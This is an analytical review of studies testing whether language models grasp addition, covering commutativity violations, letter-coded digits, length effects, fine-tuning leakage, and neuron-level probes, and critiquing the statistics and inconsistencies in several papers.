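In *Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on 100,000 addition problems, made up of about 50,000 pairs with the same two numbers in each order. The numbers range from 0 to 2⁶⁴ (about 18 quintillion). A tenth of the problems add two numbers below 100, which the models had very probably seen in both orders during training. The rest use longer numbers.

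The revised version, *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025), reports its main results for 12 models. The researchers prompted each model to think step by step and then give a final answer. Most models answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. To save money, the researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a few others only a random tenth of the problems, once each. If they sampled problems individually rather than in pairs, that tenth contains both orders of only about 500 pairs, so the study is a much weaker test of commutativity for these models than for the rest.

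Yan and colleagues tested whether language models had learned addition as a rule. A model that had learned the rule should give the same answer for A+B and B+A, still add correctly when letters replace the digits, and not become more accurate as the numbers get longer. They found failures on all three tests and concluded that the models match patterns instead of applying the rule.

### How many violations to expect

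Llama-3.1-8B has the most commutativity violations, with 13,324, and Qwen2.5-7B has 7,442. These counts are large, but inaccurate models will often get one order right and the other wrong by chance. The expected counts in the next table are not from the paper. They come from applying the formula for independent errors to each model's overall accuracy and 50,000 pairs.

| Model | Accuracy | Reported violations | Expected, one direction | Expected, both directions |
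|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 13,324 | about 12,300 | about 24,600 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 7,442 | about 7,055 | about 14,100 |

"One direction" means counting only the pairs where A+B is right and B+A is wrong. Yan and colleagues define a violation this way in their table caption but add "or vice versa" in the text, so it isn't clear which column applies.

If the count covers only one direction, both models had slightly more violations than independent errors would produce. That would be odd, because long sums are hard in either order, so the two results should match more often than chance. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy falls from about 99% on numbers of up to three digits to between 51% and 60% on numbers of 18 to 20 digits. If all lengths were equally common, this alone would lower its expected count from 7,055 to about 6,200. A count of 7,442 would require either that success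 in one order makes success in the other less likely, or that the model is clearly better at the order labelled A+B.

If the violation counts include both directions, the models had only a little over half as many violations as independent errors would produce. The two orders would then have a correlation of 0.46 for Llama and 0.47 for Qwen. Differences in length explain about 0.12 of Qwen's figure. The rest could come from other difficulties that both orders share, such as long chains of carries, or from a method that treats the two orders alike.

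The second reading is more plausible, and if it is correct, the counts are evidence against the conclusion Yan and colleagues drew from them. The comparison is rough because the accuracies are averages over repeated samples, while counting violations requires a single verdict for each order, and the count depends on how the researchers reached that verdict.

The published abstract also states that models violated commutativity in up to 20% of cases, but 13,324 out of 50,000 pairs is 26.6%.

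### Right ten times in one order, wrong ten times in the other

In the first version of the paper, Yan and colleagues used a stricter count that included only pairs a model consistently got right in one order and wrong in the other over ten samples. The accuracies in this table come from the later version.

| Model | Accuracy with digits | Consistent violations, digits | Consistent violations, letters |
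|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 1,771 | 81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 84% | 1,086 | 7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66% | 801 | 127 |
| Llama 3 70B | 69% | 432 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 87% | 278 | 0 |

Random variation between samples can't explain these pairs. If a model had a 50% chance of getting a sum right in either order, it would get about two in a million such pairs right all ten times in one order and wrong all ten times in the other. Even if all 50,000 pairs were like this, we would expect at most one to qualify. So for about 3.5% of the pairs, swapping the numbers reliably changed whether Llama 3.3 70B got the answer right.

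This is the study's best evidence that the order of the numbers affects these models' answers. It doesn't show why, and Yan and colleagues go too far when they infer "direction-specific, memorized patterns". Tokenisation could make a model process the two prompts differently, for instance, or the model could misalign the first number more often than the second. Any small change to a prompt might also turn some sums from reliably right to reliably wrong. When the researchers put the same kind of problem into a short story, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 16-digit numbers rose from 68% to 80%. An experimenter could test whether swapping the numbers has a distinct effect by making a change unrelated to order, such as adding a space, and counting how many sums go from ten right answers to ten wrong ones.

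The strict count also misses large effects of order. If a model gets A+B right 80% of the time and B+A only 20% of the time, it will get all ten A+B samples right and all ten B+A samples wrong for only about 1% of such pairs. Variation between samples probably explains why consistent violations almost vanish for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.7, although both have thousands of violations by the looser count. A larger model that answers more consistently can have a higher strict count without being more sensitive to order.

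The simpler explanation for the low letter counts is that a model that gets nearly everything wrong will rarely get one order right and the other wrong, the only case counted here as breaking commutativity. Measuring whether the two answers match would avoid this problem.

The revised paper has two more unresolved discrepancies. According to the text, the Llama models had no consistent violations with letters, but the table lists 20, 22 and 81. Also, at a temperature of 0 a model always picks the most probable token, so all ten samples should be identical. The number of violations in at least five samples should then equal the number in all ten, but the two differ, and the paper doesn't explain why.

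### Accuracy that rises with length

In the length test, a program that adds correctly should do equally well on numbers of any length, while a person should get steadily worse as the numbers get longer. Yan and colleagues report that some models' accuracy instead fell for numbers of four to six digits and recovered for numbers of eight to ten. They attribute this to the models having memorised separate patterns for particular lengths.

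The effect is much weaker in the detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy falls from 95% at four digits to 79% at nine, stays within half a point of 79% up to 13 digits, and then falls again. The only clear recovery is from 51.5% at 19 digits to 57.7% at 20. The test's design may explain this, since every 20-digit number below 2⁶⁴ begins with a 1, which makes the first column easier.

A real recovery would not rule out a general method either. A model could follow the same procedure at every length and still read some lengths more easily, as Bie and colleagues found with GPT-5.

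### Letters in place of digits

For the symbolic test, Yan and colleagues replaced the digits 0 to 9 with the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c. The prompt contained a list of single-letter sums such as a+d=i (2+1=3), instructions for adding column by column and carrying, and two worked examples. Someone who has learned to add should be able to add with these letters, though perhaps slowly.

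| Model | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.2% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.2% | 11.0% |

Several of these models exceed the 7.5% upper limit for symbolic accuracy given in the published abstract. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model trained to write out long working before answering, did best by far. The two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are Llama models with additional training on such working, also did much better with letters than ordinary Llama models of the same size. Written reasoning helped Gemini 2.0 Flash less, which scored 9.3% without it and 10.8% with it.

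One objection is that the test also measures how well a model can work in an unfamiliar code. The model has to keep ten new meanings apart, look up every column in the list and write long strings of letters without losing its place. A person who adds perfectly would also make mistakes at this, at least without practice.

Some of the study's results support the objection. Yan and colleagues report a "mapping" accuracy for some models, which appears to measure how often the model handled the code itself correctly. Qwen2.5-7B had a mapping accuracy of 0.57% and got 0.58% of the sums right. Further training on symbolic sums raised these figures to 23.5% and 30.7%. But knowing the code is not enough, because after further training on ordinary digits, the model had a mapping accuracy of 8.2% and got no symbolic sums right.

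Accuracy also depended on the length of the numbers. The version trained on symbolic sums got 97% right with numbers of up to three letters, 69% with four to six, 23% with seven to nine, and almost none beyond that. So it had learned the code well enough for short sums, but errors accumulated in longer ones.

The prompt also contains a hidden test of commutativity. The list has 55 entries instead of 100 because it gives each sum in only one order, with the larger number first. A model that needs d+a, where d is the smaller digit, has to use the entry for a+d. With random digits, 45% of columns need this reversed lookup, so a long sum almost always requires it. Neither worked example shows one, because every column has the larger digit on top or two equal digits. Some failures may therefore come from not reversing the digits, but the study didn't score these columns separately.

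In another variation, the new symbols were digits, each standing for a different digit. Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.3% on numbers of up to three digits, compared with 55% for letters in the same table. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that the model relies on familiar patterns. It could equally mean that the digits' old meanings interfere with their new ones, as they would for a person told to read every 3 as a 4.

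### Training on the sums, and explaining the rule

For the further training, Yan and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of their 100,000 problems to training and 10% to testing. Unless they kept A+B and B+A in the same set, about 80% of the test sums appeared in training in reverse. Training on ordinary digits raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 83.0% to 97.2%. But a model that memorised its training sums regardless of order, and answered the rest as accurately as before, would score 96.6% (80% plus 83% of the remaining 20%), so the improvement alone doesn't show that the model got better at adding.

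A model is unlikely to memorise that much in a single pass through the data, though. The model trained on symbolic sums scored only 31%, when the same shortcut could have taken it to 80%. Keeping both orders of each pair on the same side of the train/test split would have settled the question.

The researchers also tried explaining addition in the prompt, with rules for carrying and worked examples, and report that this consistently reduced accuracy. The first abstract gives the average loss as 81.2%, but the revised conclusion gives that figure as the maximum. The published abstract gives the loss as 29.49%, which elsewhere in the paper is the result for Qwen2.5-7B alone.

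The effect depended on the length of the examples. Another language model scored Qwen2-7B's handling of carries at 63% without the rules, 28% with three- or four-digit examples, and 57% with six- or seven-digit examples. For Llama-3.2-11B, the longer examples raised the score slightly, from 17% to 20%. Asking the models to explain addition in their own words before answering left the results about the same on average. This suggests that the form of the prompt made a large difference, which is a reason to doubt that the losses came from a conflict between the rule and what the models had learned.

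### Sums disguised as sentences

In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave models a simpler code. Each prompt listed the symbols for the digits, the plus sign and the equals sign, and the model could answer in ordinary digits or in the new symbols. The numbers had three to five digits. The same five sums appeared at every level of difficulty, and the levels differed in whether the symbols had any meaning outside the code.

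At the hardest level, the coded sum looked like a question. In one example, "what is the capital of" stood for 34,825, "France" for the plus sign, ", answer in one" for 6,071, and "word" for the equals sign, so the right answer was 40,896, not Paris. The table shows how often each model gave the right sum in 50 attempts, ten for each of the five sums.

| Symbols used | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
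|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings of letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Words that form a statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Words that form a request for a long answer | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Words that form a question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

The first row counts against the claim that models can't add without familiar digits. GPT-4o scored 94% with meaningless symbols here, compared with 9.6% in the test by Yan and colleagues. The numbers here were much shorter, and the model could translate the symbols into digits and add those. The prompt used by Yan and colleagues defined the letters only through their sums and asked for an answer in letters. Translating first is a sensible way to solve the problem, but it means that a high score doesn't show that a model can add regardless of notation.

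The lower rows show that irrelevant meanings can disrupt a sum that a model can otherwise do. GPT-4o always attempted the calculation, even at the hardest level, but got it wrong 60% of the time. De Leeuw and colleagues conclude that language models rely on statistical associations and don't really reason. But o1 was almost always right, which fits that conclusion badly. The scores for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are identical in four of the five rows, which would be a surprising coincidence and may be a copying error.

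The example also shows that a swap can change more than the order of the numbers. Exchanging 34825 and 6071 turns the sum into ", answer in one France what is the capital of word", which is no longer a question. A model might well get this order right and the original wrong, even if it adds the same way in both.

### Planting an answer that addition can't produce

When a language model gets 8+3 wrong, you can seldom tell where the wrong answer came from. In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by putting known wrong answers in the training data. They trained GPT-2 from scratch and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 to add four numbers between 1 and 999. In 1% of the training examples, the third and fourth numbers were one of ten chosen pairs, such as 91 and 497, and the target was a fixed string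 of random characters instead of the sum.

At test time, the planted pairs appeared with new first and second numbers. If the model produced the string, it was using what it had learned about the planted pair. If it produced the correct sum, it must have calculated that sum in some way, since the training data never gave a sum for a planted pair. The researchers then swapped the first two numbers, so that 21+285+91+497 became 285+21+91+497. The swap changed neither the correct sum nor the position of the planted pair, but in some cases the model switched from the string to the sum, or the other way round.

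A swap test with planted answers is easier to interpret than an ordinary one because no method of adding, good or bad, would produce the planted string. The experimenter also knows exactly which pairs have planted answers and how often they occurred in training. When a model's training data are unknown, an ordinary wrong answer could come from a memorized mistake, a slip in carrying or a misread number, and these can all look alike.

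The researchers call giving the string "memorisation", which is slightly misleading. The model gave it for combinations of four numbers that it had never seen, so it had learned a small rule, to produce this string whenever these two numbers come last. The swap shows that the order of two numbers, which should make no difference, could change whether the model followed this rule or added the numbers.

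Huang and colleagues don't report how often swapping A and B changes the outcome. They collected only pairs where it did, because they wanted examples of both behaviours with nearly identical inputs. They stopped training at a point where the model produced the string in 62% of test cases and the sum in 38%. If the outcomes in the two orders were independent, about 47% of swaps would change the result, so even a high rate would need to be compared with that figure.

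Using these examples, they found neurons whose activity differed between the two behaviours, mainly in the later layers. Shifting the activity of those neurons changed GPT-2's output from the string to the correct sum in 70% of cases, and from the sum to the string in 68%. For Llama 3.2, the figures were 92% and 67%. This is evidence that the two behaviours depend partly on different neurons.

The control experiment is weaker. Shifting the same number of randomly chosen neurons by random amounts never produced either the string or the sum, so it seems to have disrupted the model altogether. We can't tell from this what a milder shift of random neurons would have done.

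### What partial heuristics predict for a swap

Nikankin and colleagues found a third possibility in 2024, a collection of heuristics, which should respond to swapped numbers differently from stored answers or a general rule. Neurons that respond to the result should respond equally to A+B and B+A, but swapping can switch on or off those that respond to only one of the numbers.

Suppose that heuristics based on the result add 3 to the right answer's score in both orders, and that one based on the first number adds another 1 in the original order only. If a wrong answer scores 3.5, the model gets the original order right and the swapped order wrong. If the wrong answer scores only 2, the model gets both right. We would therefore expect success in the two orders to be correlated but not identical, with most violations occurring where the right and wrong answers have similar scores.

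A correlation of around 0.46 fits this, but it also fits a correct procedure with occasional slips, because sums with many carries give more chances to slip in both orders. A more direct test would be to switch off the neurons that respond to only one of the numbers and see whether violations become rarer. The result might be hard to interpret, because Nikankin and colleagues found that neurons of this kind often pass on information for later steps instead of directly raising an answer's score, so switching them off could make answers worse in both orders.

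The heuristics seem to develop early in training rather than being added later to another method, in contrast to the late change seen in grokking. The developers of Pythia-6.9B published copies of the model from different stages of training. The heuristics were already responsible for most of its arithmetic after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps, the earliest stage examined and the first with good accuracy. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage examined.

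Some heuristics would pass every swap test, so perfect agreement between A+B and B+A is no evidence against them. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that language models, which write an answer from left to right, decide whether to carry into a column by looking only at the next column to the right. In 445+357, the first column adds up to 7 and the next to 9. Whether to carry a 1 into the first column depends on the last column, which this heuristic ignores, so the model may answer 702 instead of 802. The column sums are the same in 357+445, so the model should make the same mistake there.

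In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yao Yan (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. By layer 14, probes trained on two-digit sums could distinguish a+b from b+a, where a is the larger number, almost perfectly for four-digit sums. Other probes could read the carries and the sum itself with near-perfect accuracy from about layer 19.

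The model therefore still has information about order while it is working out the sum, so order could affect the answer. But a probe can find information that the model never uses. Yao Yan argues that the sequence of stages favours calculation over recall. The sequence fits a collection of heuristics at least as well, since heuristics could also make carries and sums readable before the final answer.

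The accuracies in that study also show why counts from different experiments should be compared with caution. Qwen2.5-7B got 61% of sums of one to six digits right when the prompt was just "Calculate:" followed by the sum. With the step-by-step prompt of Yan and colleagues, it got between 89% and nearly 100% right at each of those lengths. If its errors were independent, the first result would imply that it gets exactly one of A+B and B+A right for about 48% of pairs, and the second would imply at most about 19%.

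### Newer models and models with tools

Published counts of commutativity violations between A+B and B+A cover only models from 2024 and early 2025. More recent work on arithmetic has mainly measured accuracy. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested addition at different lengths with Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) analyses how accuracy varies with length, carries and format in models that write out their working. These models got between 97.7% and 99.6% of two-digit sums right, and fewer with four and six digits.

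The errors that Bie and colleagues found in 2025 models suggest how swapping the numbers might affect the answers. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were carrying errors, which should be equally likely in either order. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's came from misaligning the numbers. If it misaligns them in both orders, it will usually give two different wrong answers and fail a test of whether the answers agree. Yan and colleagues only compared whether each answer was right or wrong, so their method would not count this as a violation.

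Tool use changes what the test measures. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually added the numbers with a short Python script and made far fewer mistakes. The remaining mistakes occurred when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly. When it uses the tool and copies the result correctly, its answers to A+B and B+A will agree because Python's addition is commutative. An experimenter has to switch the tool off to find out what the model itself has learned, and should test it both with and without written reasoning, since a model that does badly when it has to answer at once may still be able to carry out the procedure in writing.
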